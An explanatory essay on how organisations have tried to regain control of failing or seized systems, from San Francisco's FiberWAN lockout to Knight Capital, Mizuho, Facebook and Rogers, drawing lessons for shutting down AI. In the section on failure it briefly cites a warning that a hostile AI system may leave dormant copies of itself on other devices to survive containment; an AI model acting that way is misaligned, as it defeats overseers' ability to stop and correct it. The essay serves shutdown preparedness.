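# How organisations have failed to take back control of critical systems, and what this means for shutting down AI

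## What it means to lose control of a system and try to regain it

An organisation has operational control of a system when its people can, in practice, start, stop, change and correct it. Banks, hospitals and governments depend on systems, usually software, that they could no longer easily do without, and they increasingly use artificial intelligence (AI) for such work. A takeback is an organisation's attempt to regain operational control of a system it relies on. Switching off a faulty or dangerous AI system is also a takeback, so earlier attempts with older technology are worth studying.

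An organisation can own a system, or be legally responsible for what it does, without having operational control of it. A company can own software that only its supplier knows how to run, and it may be held liable for damage that it had no means of stopping.

In July 2008, San Francisco lost administrative control of a network it owned. The city's telecommunications department ran FiberWAN, a fibre-optic network that carried email, databases and internet access for more than 65 departments. But one engineer, Terry Childs, held the only working passwords, and when managers reassigned him on 9 July he refused to hand them over. *The People v. Terry Childs*, the appeal court opinion upholding his conviction for disrupting computer services, describes the case in detail and is available on FindLaw. The network ran for twelve days without an outage, but neither the city's staff nor its hired experts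 could diagnose a problem, change a setting, connect a new department or remove Childs as administrator. They could have cut the power, but Childs had stored the main routers' settings only in memory that is erased when the power goes off, so the network would not have come back. He had also applied to copyright the settings as his own, after acknowledging that they belonged to the city, but legal ownership did not determine who could log in.

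Wahlström and Rollenhagen (2013), writing about safety management in nuclear power, argue that controlling a system requires four things: a model of the system, the ability to observe it, the ability to act on it, and a preference among outcomes. San Francisco still knew what outcome it wanted, but it had no copy of the network's settings and could neither inspect the network nor change it.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) defines control more broadly, as the ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them. On this view, it always matters who is in control and at what level. A delivery company, for example, does not need to steer its trucks itself as long as the parcels arrive. By this definition, the city's departments lost very little control in July 2008, because their email still worked, while the network's managers lost nearly all of theirs. The broader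 definition also explains why regaining operational control may not be enough. A hospital that has switched off an infected records system has regained operational control of it but still cannot look up its patients' records.

Much writing on AI gives "loss of control" a more drastic meaning. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses it for AI systems that operate outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. San Francisco's lockout doesn't fit that definition, because someone had control throughout, although it was the wrong person. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) found no agreed definition. In the car industry the phrase can mean a swerve away from the driver's intended path, and within AI policy definitions differ on whether control can ever be regained. The paper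 ranks cases by severity and persistence, from a "deviation", which does some harm and is fairly easy to contain, up to human extinction. San Francisco's lockout would be a deviation. The definition closest to the operational sense is in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It concerns people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" (quoted in Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025, *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*).

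### How organisations lose control

Automation can act faster than the people in charge of it, so operators may have a working stop command, an instruction that halts a system's effects on the world, and still give it after the damage is done. Barrett and colleagues borrow a checklist from safety engineering of the ways control can fail: a controller doesn't act when necessary, acts when unnecessary, acts at the wrong time, or acts for the wrong length of time. They expect errors of timing and duration to be particularly hard to overcome with AI, because human controllers and AI systems can work at such different speeds. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, raises a related worry about groups of AI agents that interact too quickly for anyone to step in.

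A fault can also lock the operators out. This happened on a small scale in San Francisco in December 2007, seven months before the dispute, when the city's Human Services Agency lost power. After the power returned, the agency's computers could not rejoin the network because the device that connected them had lost its settings. Childs reloaded the settings and restored the connection. He was available and willing to help then, but the city could not count on that the following July.

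An attacker who seizes the controls is harder to deal with than a fault, because the attacker adapts to each countermeasure. Gruetzemacher bases a framework for AI emergencies on this difference. An accidental spiral ends once somebody breaks the connection that drives it, but defenders facing an adversary need a planned series of progressively stronger measures to fall back on.

Dependence on a supplier develops gradually, often without anything breaking. The supplier's staff hold the passwords, the code or the know-how, and the customer eventually finds that it cannot run the system without them. An organisation can come to depend on a single employee in the same way. Childs's hold on the network began as this sort of dependence and ended as something close to a seizure. The courts also had trouble with the boundary between the two. Childs argued that the law under which prosecutors charged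 him was meant for hackers and did not cover employees, but the judges disagreed.

### The steps of a takeback

A takeback has seven steps. Some of them overlap in practice, but each has its own requirement.

1. Notice: somebody who understands the system must get a sign that it no longer does what its operators tell it.
2. Decide: a person with the authority to accept the cost of acting must be within reach.
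3. Stop: the organisation needs a stop command that works on the system as it is today, preferably one that staff have tried.
4. Reach the controls: engineers need a way in that does not depend on the system or its network, which is called out-of-band access.
5. Do the work another way: this step, manual fallback, needs people or simpler tools that can carry the load while the system is off.
6. Restore: a clean restore needs copies that the organisation knows to be free of the fault or the intruder.
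7. Check: somebody needs a test of control that does not rely on the system's own reports.

A recovery capacity is anything an organisation has before the crisis that helps it through these steps, such as an offline backup or trained staff.

Standard guidance for computer incidents divides the process into broader stages. *Incident Response*, the current guidance from the American standards agency, NIST (2025), uses three: detecting, responding and recovering. It treats preparation as part of wider risk management. Gruetzemacher's sequence for AI is detection, verification, containment, removal of the threat and recovery. A heading like "respond" is convenient for a manual, but it covers steps that can fail separately. An organisation may be able to stop a system without being able to log in to it, or may have access but depend on the system too much to stop it.

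San Francisco's trouble started with the first two steps. Childs's supervisor, Herbert Tong, learned in May 2007 that Childs's assistant no longer had access to the network. Tong understood the danger of relying on one man, but he put off confronting Childs because he feared that Childs would work more slowly on an unfinished project. The department's chief operating officer did not learn that Childs alone had access until after an angry scene at the data centre in June 2008.

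When the managers finally acted, they took Childs's keys, pager and phone, but not the city laptop in his backpack, which held the access codes and a backup of the settings. Staff then searched his locked laboratory and found running devices, wired through holes in the sides of filing cabinets, that could have let somebody into the network from outside. Unplugging these from the network removed that risk but did not help the managers regain control. The day before the meeting, Childs had disabled the ports that engineers use as a last resort to log in to a router directly. That morning, he had also restricted access so that even the right passwords would work only from a single computer.

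By 17 July the gentler methods had failed, and the technicians turned to ones that risked interrupting service. They also postponed a power cut planned for the building on 19 July because they feared it would wipe the network. On 21 July Childs, whom police had arrested nine days earlier, gave the passwords and the backup to the mayor through his lawyer. The first login attempt still failed, and he had to supply more information. Engineers later found his access restrictions on every department's connecting devices, and their recovery work lasted until late November. The network kept running throughout, so the city never had to do its work by other means.

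### Failure, and the time a service can spare

An attempt to regain control of a system can fail in three ways. The organisation may never regain control, and so have to replace the system or live with the loss. It may regain control only after the serious harm is done. Or it may restore the service and announce that it is back in control while the fault or intruder is still inside. Gruetzemacher warns of this third failure with a hostile AI system. If responders lift containment before removing the threat, they are back where they started, and the system may have left dormant copies of itself on other devices.

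By these definitions San Francisco's takeback succeeded, though with a good deal of luck. A long power failure at the wrong moment could have erased the settings, and the passwords came from Childs, not from the experts. Rebuilding the settings from nothing was unattractive mainly because of the disruption, which could have lasted for days, rather than the cost. An expert testified at the trial that a rebuild would have cost $300,000, while the city paid outside consultants $646,000 to evaluate the network and used staff time worth another $220,000.

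A service's tolerable outage is the longest time it can go without a system before the harm becomes unacceptable. The usual technical name is maximum tolerable downtime. NIST's *MTD* defines this limit as the point at which the disruption significantly harms the organisation's mission. TechTarget stresses that it is therefore a question for the whole business as well as its technicians.

Suppose a dairy uses software to plan which lorry collects milk from which farm, and the farms' tanks hold two days' milk. If the software fails for an afternoon, it does little harm. After two days the tanks are full and the farmers start pouring milk away, so the tolerable outage is two days. If a clean restore takes four days, switching the software off means throwing away two days' milk, and the manager will hesitate to do it even with an intruder in the system. If the drivers have a paper list of routes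 that lets them collect two-thirds of the milk, the tanks fill at a third of the speed and last six days, which is long enough for the four-day restore.

Stopping a system ends the damage it is doing, but people who depend on it may then be harmed by its absence. An attempt to regain control can come too late to prevent either kind of harm. Gruetzemacher argues that leaders will more readily authorise a drastic shutdown if they know that the resulting harm will be manageable. This is an argument, not a finding, but San Francisco behaved much as it predicts, avoiding risky methods for eight days while the network still worked. Shutdown readiness for AI is based on the same reasoning. It means being able to switch an AI system off when needed, keep it off, and cope with the consequences.

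### How far the evidence reaches

Most detailed evidence about attempts to regain control of a system comes from official inquiries, regulators' orders and court cases, which exist because something went badly wrong. Quiet successes leave almost no trace. TechTarget cites a survey in which companies averaged 86 outages a year, with an average length of more than three hours. Few of those outages can have involved a real loss of control, but some surely did, and there is no official inquiry when an engineer quickly restores a system from a good backup.

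Inquiries also take place after the outcome is known, which makes Tong's delay look more foolish than it did at the time. He had a hard-working engineer and a project that he hoped to see finished in six to nine months. He believed that a password-recovery feature would let a successor in if necessary, and he did not know that Childs would go on to keep all the network's settings in memory that a restart would erase. According to lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare, accidents often happen when the people in control misunderstand the system. Such misunderstandings are much easier to recognise afterwards. If Childs had moved quietly to another project, Tong's patience would have looked like good management, and no court would have described it.

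Records like these can still show how a step fails, but not how often. One well-documented lockout proves that a backup can be useless to everyone except the person who encrypted it. Estimating what share of attempts to regain control fail, or how much a tested stop command improves the odds of success, would also require counting the successes and the organisations whose weaknesses never caused trouble. The closest thing to a rate in the San Francisco case came from the prosecution's side, which said that fewer than one in a thousand Cisco networks worldwide had needed this kind of intervention. That figure measures how rare the trouble was, not how many of the rescues worked. If several unrelated organisations fail at the same step for the same reason, that reason deserves to be taken seriously, but the records don't justify putting a percentage on it.

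The most complete records come from very different fields. Knight Capital, an American trading firm, lost control of its automated system. Ireland's health service lost control of its computers to criminals. The British Post Office relied on a supplier for Horizon, its branch accounting system. The AI cases, which include withdrawals of models and failures of containment, date from 2025 and 2026.

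## Stopping an automated system before the damage is done

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital lost control of the software that sent its share orders to the market. The firm took about 45 minutes to stop it and lost more than $460 million. Knight owned the software, its own engineers were working on it, and there was no attacker, but the firm lacked time. The case is therefore useful for studying the first three steps of a takeback: noticing, deciding and stopping.

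*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) reconstructs the morning's events. It is the order that settled the case brought against the firm by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share trading. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

### How the fault reached the market

Knight accounted for roughly a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. One of its main systems, a router called SMARS, split each customer's order into smaller orders and sent them to exchanges. An old feature of the router, Power Peg, used a counter to track when a customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter elsewhere in the router's code without checking whether Power Peg still worked. After that change, Power Peg would send orders without end if anything switched it on.

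Nothing did so for seven years. Then the New York Stock Exchange prepared a new programme for small investors' orders, due to start on 1 August 2012, and Knight wrote new router code to take part. A flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, would switch on the new code. Knight reused the flag that had once switched on Power Peg. Reusing it was safe only if the new code replaced the old on every server. Knight installed the new code in stages from 27 July, and a technician missed one of the eight servers. No second technician checked the work, and no written procedure required a second check.

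Some market experts also blamed the pace of change at the exchanges. *In Knight Capital fiasco, a flurry of rule changes* (Gandel, 2012) reports 35 changes to the New York exchange's trading rules that year, and the new programme was approved only a month before it started. But the exchange had published the details the previous October, Knight had tested the system successfully, and its rivals seem to have had no similar trouble.

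The first warning came at about 8:01 that morning, when a few early orders reached the router and an internal system began emailing a group of staff about an error, "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30. They named the router and the defunct feature, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

At 9:30 the seven updated servers handled their orders correctly, while the eighth started running Power Peg. Another part of Knight's systems recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but it could not pass this on to the router. The router turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, covering more than 397 million shares. The prices of 37 of those stocks moved by more than 10 per cent, and Knight made up over half of the trading in them. Other investors therefore traded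 at distorted prices, and some gained while others lost.

### Why nobody stopped it

Senior staff realised something was wrong almost as soon as the market opened, when they noticed a large position building up in the "33 Account". This account held, among other things, trades that Knight's systems could not match to a customer's order, and it had a limit of $2 million. But PMON, the monitor staff were watching, only showed positions after the trades had happened. It could not block orders and gave no automatic alerts. It did not display the limit either, so staff had to know the figure already. In heavy trading it also fell behind and showed the wrong numbers. Because the account collected trades from several sources, staff could not quickly tell where these trades were coming from.

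Knight's staff could see that something was wrong but didn't know the cause, and the firm had no procedure for that situation. The technology team searched for the fault while the router went on trading. The SEC criticised Knight for giving staff no clear guidance on when to disconnect the router. It did not suggest that disconnecting it would have been technically hard. An engineer who did so would have interrupted customers' business on the first day of a new programme, on the evidence of one strange account. Few people will do that unless somebody senior has told them beforehand that they may.

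One attempted repair then spread the fault. The team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, a reasonable first guess given that the trouble had started on the day the new software went live. But the previous version contained Power Peg, and orders were still arriving with the reused flag, so the seven servers began to malfunction in the same way as the eighth. This repair made things visibly worse, but some failed repairs appear to work.

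Knight had missed an earlier chance to find the weakness. In October 2011 one of its trading desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise and lost nearly $7.5 million on the Monday morning. Knight changed that one system and added an item to a checklist, but did not ask whether its other systems could also send unwanted orders. Its compliance review was also too narrow. Staff mostly listed the firm's existing controls and confirmed that they worked, which could not reveal missing controls, and they did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

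Knight did regain control, but only after the serious harm was done, which makes this a failed takeback.

### What each minute cost

A simple model helps to show where the money went:

*loss ≈ rate of damage × (time to notice + time to decide + time to stop) + cost of unwinding*

Unwinding means undoing what the system did before it stopped. Knight had to get rid of billions of dollars' worth of shares it had never meant to trade.

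Knight lost $460 million, or about $10 million for each of the 45 minutes the router ran. That includes losses from closing the unwanted positions afterwards, so the growth of those positions is a better measure of how fast the router was running. When it stopped, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 stocks. In another 74, it had sold about $3.15 billion more than it had bought, largely shares that it did not own and would have to buy later. Together, these positions came to $6.65 billion, having grown by an average of about $2.5 million a second. Knight eventually lost about seven cents on each dollar of them.

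At that speed the 33 Account would have reached its $2 million limit in about a second. If the limit had blocked further orders, and Knight had still lost seven cents on each dollar of position, its total loss would have been about $140,000.

A rule for staff, set in advance, would also have prevented most of the loss without any new technology. If Knight had told its staff to disconnect the router whenever nobody could explain the 33 Account within five minutes, it would have lost about $51 million at the average rate, a ninth of the actual loss. Acting on the emails before 9:30 would have prevented the loss altogether.

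These sums leave a lot out. The rate was certainly not constant, and it probably rose when the bad repair spread the fault to more servers. If the router had started at a tenth of its average speed, the limit would have taken eight seconds to trip instead of one. The account also held other kinds of trades, so part of the $2 million may already have been in use. The $140,000 figure may be too high, because selling a small position moves the price less than selling a huge one. The SEC did not say how much of the 45 minutes was spent deciding and how much stopping, though little of it can have been spent noticing. A limit that acted within seconds would still have made the loss trivial instead of ruinous.

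### Mizuho's cancellations

In December 2005 the Japanese brokerage Mizuho Securities noticed its mistake and decided what to do within a minute and a half. It still lost about ¥40 billion, because its stop command did not work.

J-Com, a staffing company, began trading on the Tokyo Stock Exchange on 8 December. A Mizuho employee meant to sell one share for ¥610,000 but offered 610,000 shares for ¥1 each, which was 42 times the number of shares in existence. The employee overrode the terminal's price warning by pressing Enter twice. The Tokyo High Court later established the sequence of events to the second. The law professor Mihoko Sumida translated the court's findings into German in *Haftung der Börse für eine fehlerhaft unterlassene Handelsunterbrechung im Falle eines Mistrade*.

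| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 9:27:56 | Mizuho's order enters the market |
| About 9:28 | Staff at Mizuho and at the exchange both spot it |
| 9:29:21 | Mizuho sends a cancellation, with 1,822 shares sold |
| 9:29:26 | The exchange's system replies that the order is already complete |
| 9:31:29 | Sales reach 14,696 shares, more than J-Com has issued |
| 9:33:25 | Sales reach 43,535 shares |
| 9:35:25 | Mizuho tells the exchange by phone that it cannot cancel |
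| 9:35:43 | Mizuho starts buying the shares itself |
| 9:37:17 | Mizuho finishes buying |
| 9:37:25 | The exchange phones to say that it will halt trading |

*The Legal Responsibilities of the Stock Exchange to Participants* (Senzu, 2013), a study of an earlier Tokyo District Court ruling, gives nearly the same times.

The exchange explained the failed cancellation in a public statement, *To All Investors and Concerned Parties*. The exchange's software treated any order priced outside the day's permitted range as an order at the edge of that range, so the ¥1 offer became an offer at ¥572,000. A fault stopped the software from cancelling a converted order while it was still matching buyers with that order. Mizuho tried five more times to cancel the order and three times to change it. The exchange at first blamed Mizuho for entering the cancellation wrongly, but later apologised. The fault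 had caused no trouble in the more than five years the trading system had been running. The cancel command would have passed a test on an ordinary order, so a stop command needs testing under the abnormal conditions in which people will use it.

In the model's terms, Mizuho took 85 seconds to notice and decide, and spent nearly eight minutes trying to stop the order. If the first cancellation had worked, Mizuho would have had to buy back fewer than 2,000 shares.

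The exchange could itself halt trading in J-Com. Its staff rang Mizuho within two minutes of the order to ask whether it was a mistake. When one employee raised the possibility of a halt, others doubted the need, since it would stop other firms from trading the shares. They also assumed that Mizuho would cancel its own order. At 9:32 Mizuho told them only that it was taking measures, and three minutes later it explained that the cancellations were failing. Eventually a Mizuho employee thought of buying the shares. An order restriction limited the first purchase to 500, so Mizuho bought the rest through one of the exchange's own terminals, 467,688 shares in all by Senzu's account.

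The Japan Times' *TSE won't appeal Mizuho ruling* (2009) put the loss at about ¥40.7 billion, and Mizuho sued the exchange for ¥41.5 billion. In July 2013 the High Court awarded it ¥10.7 billion plus interest. The judges held the exchange liable for failing to halt trading. They did not hold it liable for the software fault, because its contract with Mizuho excluded liability for anything short of gross negligence and they were not convinced that the fault had been easy to find. They thought the staff could easily have recognised an emergency by 9:33:30 and stopped trading by 9:35, allowing a minute for the halt itself. The exchange was liable only for losses after that time, and the court reduced these by 30 per cent because Mizuho had no cap on order size and no second check after a warning. The award became final on 4 September 2015, when the Supreme Court rejected both sides' appeals,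 as Mizuho Securities announced in *The Conclusion of our lawsuit against Tokyo Stock Exchange, Inc* (2015).

The award allows a rough estimate of what the delay cost. If ¥10.7 billion was 70 per cent of the losses after 9:35, the total was about ¥15 billion in little more than two minutes, compared with about ¥25 billion in the seven minutes before. Losses were therefore growing nearly twice as fast at the end, and a model that assumes a constant rate would understate the benefit of stopping a few minutes sooner.

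The District Court had also put 70 per cent of the blame on the exchange. Senzu thinks this was too harsh on the exchange, and compares Mizuho to a householder who carelessly starts a fire and then complains about the firefighters. Senzu also doubts that anyone can say exactly when the power to halt trading becomes a duty, and Sumida finds the High Court's choice of 9:35 poorly explained. These are fair objections to how the judges divided the damages, but they don't change the fact that two organisations each had a stop command, and that for several minutes the one whose command worked was waiting for the other.

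### Limits and kill functions in trading rules

Knight was already subject to a rule that should have prevented its loss. The SEC adopted the rule in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), and most brokers had to comply from July 2011. The rule's text, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), requires controls that reject any order that would take a customer or the firm past a pre-set credit or capital threshold. The controls must also reject orders of abnormal price or size and apparent duplicates. The chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply with the rule.

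An automatic limit of this kind reduces the time to notice, decide and stop to almost nothing, because the computer blocks the order before it leaves the firm. People make the decision earlier, when they choose the threshold. The rule does not require a separate stop command. The rule also did not ensure compliance. Knight's chief executive certified in March 2012 that the firm had "processes" to comply, but the missing limits only came to light in August. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) described as its first case under the rule.

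The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) also requires any firm that trades by algorithm to have "kill functionality", the ability to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at every exchange it uses. The firm must also be able to tell which algorithm, trader or client is behind each order, which Knight's staff could not do in time. *Kill functionality* (2017), from the European markets regulator ESMA, explains that a firm may use several switches and procedures instead of a single button, so long as one decision is enough to withdraw all its orders.

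The same regulation requires automatic limits on the price, value and volume of orders and on the number of messages. It also requires a throttle, which disables a trading strategy after a set number of repeated executions until a designated person turns it back on. A throttle on Knight's router would have been well suited to catching Power Peg. Monitoring systems must raise an alert within five seconds, and compliance staff must always be able to contact someone with access to the kill function. Firms must test their shutdown arrangements every year.

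A companion measure, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), covers the situation Mizuho was in. Exchanges must have a kill function, so that a member that is technically unable to delete its own orders can ask the exchange to cancel them.

Compliance with these rules is uneven. ESMA (2026) said that national supervisors had come to differ in how they handled controls on orders, among other things, and it issued new guidance in February. According to Linklaters' *MiFID II*, that guidance draws on a 2024 review that followed a sudden crash in Nordic share prices in 2022. The law firm CMS, in *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, reports that ESMA regards hard blocks, which reject an order outright, as mandatory, but only strongly recommends soft blocks, which a trader can override. The warning on Mizuho's terminal was a soft block that took two key presses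 to override.

American brokers have had trouble choosing their thresholds. The industry's self-regulator, FINRA (2025), reviews their controls each year. FindKnowDo's *FINRA Highlights Compliance Focus for 2026* reports that FINRA's latest findings include firms setting unreasonable capital and credit thresholds and failing to document their reasons for choosing them. A threshold far above what a firm could afford to lose satisfies a checklist but doesn't protect the firm.

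### When a halt does harm

Traders have a serious objection to automatic halts. A halt can go off by mistake, and even a justified one can leave a firm holding positions it does not want. A kill function cancels only orders that have not yet gone through. If Knight had used one at 9:40, it would still have held about $1.5 billion of unwanted positions, assuming it had built them up at the average rate. A halt can also interrupt a firm that is buying shares in one market and selling a matching contract in another, leaving it with the shares but no protection against a fall in their price. Limits can also get in the way of a rescue, as the 500-share restriction did at Mizuho.

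European rules partly address this. A firm must be able to shut an algorithm down without disrupting the market, and it must have another way to manage the remaining orders and positions. In exceptional cases, it may let a blocked order through if the risk managers verify it and a designated person authorises it. ESMA suggests gradual procedures, so that a firm need not always withdraw everything at once. A firm could also design its limits to block only orders that enlarge a position, so that its traders can still reduce it.

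A false alarm would also have cost Knight far less than the failure did. If each one had cost $1 million in lost business and awkward positions, which is a guess, 460 of them would have cost as much as that one morning. Daily false alarms would still be intolerable, and a $2 million limit on an account as mixed as the 33 Account might have caused them. That is a reason to choose the limit more carefully or separate the accounts, rather than leave the limit unenforced.

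The case for automatic halts is strong in trading, but it depends on two features that other fields may lack. First, a halted broker's customers can usually take their orders elsewhere, so the tolerable outage is much longer than the seconds in which the damage builds up. A hospital's patients can't move so easily. Second, every order has a price and a size, so a computer can add up the exposure and compare it with a limit. The harm an AI agent might do by deleting files or sending messages can't be totalled in this way. The agent's operators could cap the number of actions, but a single action might do the harm.

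A stop function can also break down along with the system it is meant to stop. In a later failure at the Tokyo exchange, involving a faulty memory card, the function for suspending trading became unusable. According to a committee's report published by the exchange's parent company, JPX, the exchange suspended trading by cutting off its load balancers, the devices that distribute incoming traffic, and could not reopen that day. A 2021 outage at Facebook also disabled the tools its engineers needed to end it.

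## Reaching the controls when the way in has failed too

Knight's engineers could log in to their servers throughout the 45-minute crisis. Other organisations have known that something was wrong but been unable to reach the controls, often because their engineers repair a network through that same network. They keep passwords on its servers, phone each other over its lines and enter buildings with badges that a computer on the network has to check. When the network fails, they lose the tools they need to repair it, a problem engineers call a circular dependency.

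These loops form without anyone planning them. Meta (2022), formerly Facebook, explains that engineers deal with the minor dependencies they know about while other links between systems grow unchecked and become hard to undo.

The usual protection is out-of-band access. For example, a company might connect a router's maintenance port to a modem on another firm's phone line. But if the engineer must first fetch a password from a server on the main network, a failure of that network still locks the engineer out.

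### Facebook, 4 October 2021

Facebook's data centres exchange traffic over a private "backbone" of tens of thousands of miles of fibre-optic cable. Routers at the junctions direct the traffic. The rest of the internet finds Facebook through two shared systems. The Domain Name System (DNS) turns a name such as facebook.com into a numerical address. Routers use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce to other networks which addresses they can reach.

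Facebook published an engineering account the day after the outage. During routine maintenance, somebody issued a command meant to measure the backbone's spare capacity, but it disconnected the whole backbone. An audit tool should have blocked the command, but the tool had a bug. When Communications of the ACM asked about the tool, Facebook declined to add anything, so outsiders still don't know what the command or the bug was.

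A safety feature then made the outage worse. Facebook's DNS servers were in smaller buildings around the world, and they withdrew their BGP announcements whenever they lost contact with the data centres. This makes sense when one site has a bad connection. When the backbone failed, however, every site lost contact at once and withdrew its announcements. The DNS servers were still running, but the rest of the internet could not find them.

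Martinho and Strickx, in *Understanding how Facebook disappeared from the Internet*, described Facebook's outage from outside the company, using data from Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites. They saw a burst of routing changes from Facebook at about 15:40 UTC. The name facebook.com stopped working about ten minutes later and came back at 21:20.

Facebook's engineers could not reach the data centres by their normal route because the network was down. Their out-of-band route was down too, and the loss of DNS broke many of the internal tools they would have used to investigate. The account doesn't explain why the out-of-band route failed, which is the detail other companies could have learned most from. Snopes' *What Caused the October 2021 Facebook Outage?* (2021) reports that employees also lost email and internal messaging, and that their badges stopped opening office doors.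 DatacenterDynamics' *Facebook blames major outage on maintenance work* adds that they could not use the company's security login.

Facebook therefore sent engineers to the data centres. It had made the buildings hard to enter and the routers hard to modify, even for someone with physical access. Activating the secure access procedures took extra time. The engineers could confirm the cause and reconnect the backbone only once they were inside.

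They then had to restart the services without causing a second failure. Power use at individual data centres had dropped by tens of megawatts, and a sudden return of traffic could have damaged electrical equipment or crashed the software again. For years Facebook had run "storm" drills, in which it deliberately took a service, a data centre or a whole region offline. Its engineers had learned from these how to bring the load back gradually, and they did so without another general failure. But no drill had ever simulated the loss of the entire backbone, so the drills had not prepared staff for being locked out.

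The return was also less smooth inside Meta than it looked to users. Meta (2023) reported that tens of thousands of engineers and thousands of reconnecting systems began querying the monitoring tools at once. Some of those tools faced four to ten times their usual daily peak load. Monitoring worked poorly for several hours, so engineers could send commands again but had trouble seeing their effects.

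### Rogers, 8 July 2022

Nine months later the telecoms company Rogers lost its mobile, home internet and landline services across Canada, affecting more than 12 million customers. The country's regulator, the CRTC, commissioned an independent review, Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024).

All of Rogers' services ran over one core network, which the company was upgrading in seven phases. It initially rated the project as high risk, but after several phases went well, an algorithm lowered the rating of the sixth to "low", which let staff skip laboratory tests and senior approval. During that phase, staff deleted a filter that limited how much routing information reached the core routers. The routers had no overload limit of their own and crashed within minutes.

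| Approximate time since the change | Event |
|---|---|
| 0:00 (4:43 a.m. Eastern time) | Staff delete the filter |
| 0:15 | The flood of routing data has overwhelmed all the core routers |
| 0:47 | The incident manager starts a conference call |
| 1:17 | The chief technology officer warns rival companies of a possible cyberattack |
| 2:07 | Staff reach the network operations centre |
| 3:56 | Rogers notifies the companies that run the 9-1-1 emergency networks |
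| 4:11 | Rogers posts its first message to customers |
| Nearly 5:00 | Rogers sends rival companies' SIM cards to its remote sites |
| About 14:00 | Engineers identify the cause |
| 26:17 | The outage ends |

Rogers had a management network for reaching its equipment remotely, but it ran over the core network. The operations centre had no backup connection from another company. Most staff relied on Rogers for their own phones and internet, so Rogers struggled even to assemble its emergency team. The company had a few SIM cards from rivals, but not enough.

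It is hard to say how much of the delay came from the lockout. Staff reached the operations centre in about two hours, but finding the cause took roughly twelve more. As Xona Partners explain, the engineers at first had no error logs from the failed routers, and the company had made several changes that night, so they did not know which to reverse. They concentrated on the core routers, which had crashed, but the mistake was in the distribution routers that fed them. With a separate management network they could have read the logs much sooner, but they would still have had several possible causes to check.

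The failure also cut many customers off from emergency services. Rogers' radio masts were still working, so many phones stayed connected to its network instead of switching to a rival's to call 9-1-1. Some calls got through on the older 2G and 3G systems, and some newer phones looked for another network by themselves. Removing the SIM card would have made customers' phones do the same, but Rogers didn't tell them. The tolerable outage for emergency calls is minutes at most, so for that service this was a failed takeback, even though Rogers did regain control of its network.

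Rogers handled the restart well, limiting the rate at which phones could reconnect, as it had learned to do from an outage in April 2021. Afterwards it put overload limits on the routers and built a management network with its own equipment and connections. It also bought links from other companies for its operations centre and other important sites, and gave rivals' SIM cards to everyone on its emergency teams. *Telecom* (2024), a letter to Rogers from the regulator, the CRTC, says that these measures addressed the cause of the outage and that Rogers had confirmed carrying out the reviewers' further recommendations.

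Rogers had held drills before the outage, but they had not revealed that the operations centre depended on the network it was supposed to repair, or that staff would have no way of calling each other. Xona Partners recommend going beyond "tabletop" drills, in which people talk through an emergency in a meeting room. A team that starts a drill in one room with working phones may never discover that a real outage would prevent it from gathering.

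### Millions of locked machines

Facebook and Rogers could each restore service by repairing a limited number of routers. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed Windows computers as they started up. Microsoft estimated in *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than one per cent of all Windows machines. Many of them belonged to organisations running critical services.

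The repair was simple. Somebody had to restart the machine in safe mode, which loads only the essential parts of Windows, and delete one file. But a computer that crashes while starting usually can't receive instructions over a network, so remote tools were little help. If every machine had needed 15 minutes of work, the repairs would have taken about 2.1 million hours, or roughly a thousand working years. The true figure was probably lower. Microsoft sent hundreds of engineers to help customers and, with CrowdStrike's help, developed a faster fix for machines in its Azure cloud service.

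Encryption made the repairs harder. Many organisations protect their hard drives with BitLocker, a Windows feature that can require a long recovery key before anyone can repair the machine. TechTarget's *BitLocker workaround may offer aid for CrowdStrike customers* reports that the outage itself prevented some organisations from getting their keys, which some administrators had stored on servers that the same update had crashed. A printed list of keys in a safe would have avoided this problem, but the list would have needed guarding.

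Within days CrowdStrike published an experimental procedure for getting past the key prompt. Pascal Gujer, a security researcher who tested it, told TechTarget that it did not break the encryption, since the user still needed a password to log in. Machines set to require a PIN at startup still required that too. More generally, Directions on Microsoft (2024) said that Microsoft's own tools offered little help in recovering encrypted machines, even though the company was about to turn on encryption by default on more machines.

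### Security that slows the repair

Facebook's own security measures slowed its engineers down. Santosh Janardhan, its vice-president of infrastructure, defended the measures in the company's account because he thought much better security every day was worth a slower recovery from an event he hoped would be rare.

A rough calculation supports him. If the security measures added two hours to the outage, and a similar outage happens once in ten years, they add an average of twelve minutes of downtime a year. An intruder who could walk up to a router and change its settings might do far more damage than that. But whether the measures are worthwhile depends on the service. People could manage without Facebook for an extra two hours more easily than a phone company's customers could manage without emergency calls.

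Janardhan's argument also covers only part of the delay. It justifies strong doors and routers that are hard to tamper with, but it doesn't explain why the out-of-band route had to fail when the backbone did. A company can have strict security without making the emergency route depend on the system it is meant to help restore.

Cloudflare faced the same conflict on 18 November 2025, when an automatic update doubled the size of a file used to detect bots and the larger file crashed software across its network. According to Prince (2025), in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, the first errors reached customers at 11:28 UTC, and core traffic was mostly flowing again by 14:30. Staff at first suspected an attack, partly because Cloudflare's status page had also gone down. The company hosts that page entirely outside its own network so that it stays up during an outage, and the page's failure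 turned out to be a coincidence.

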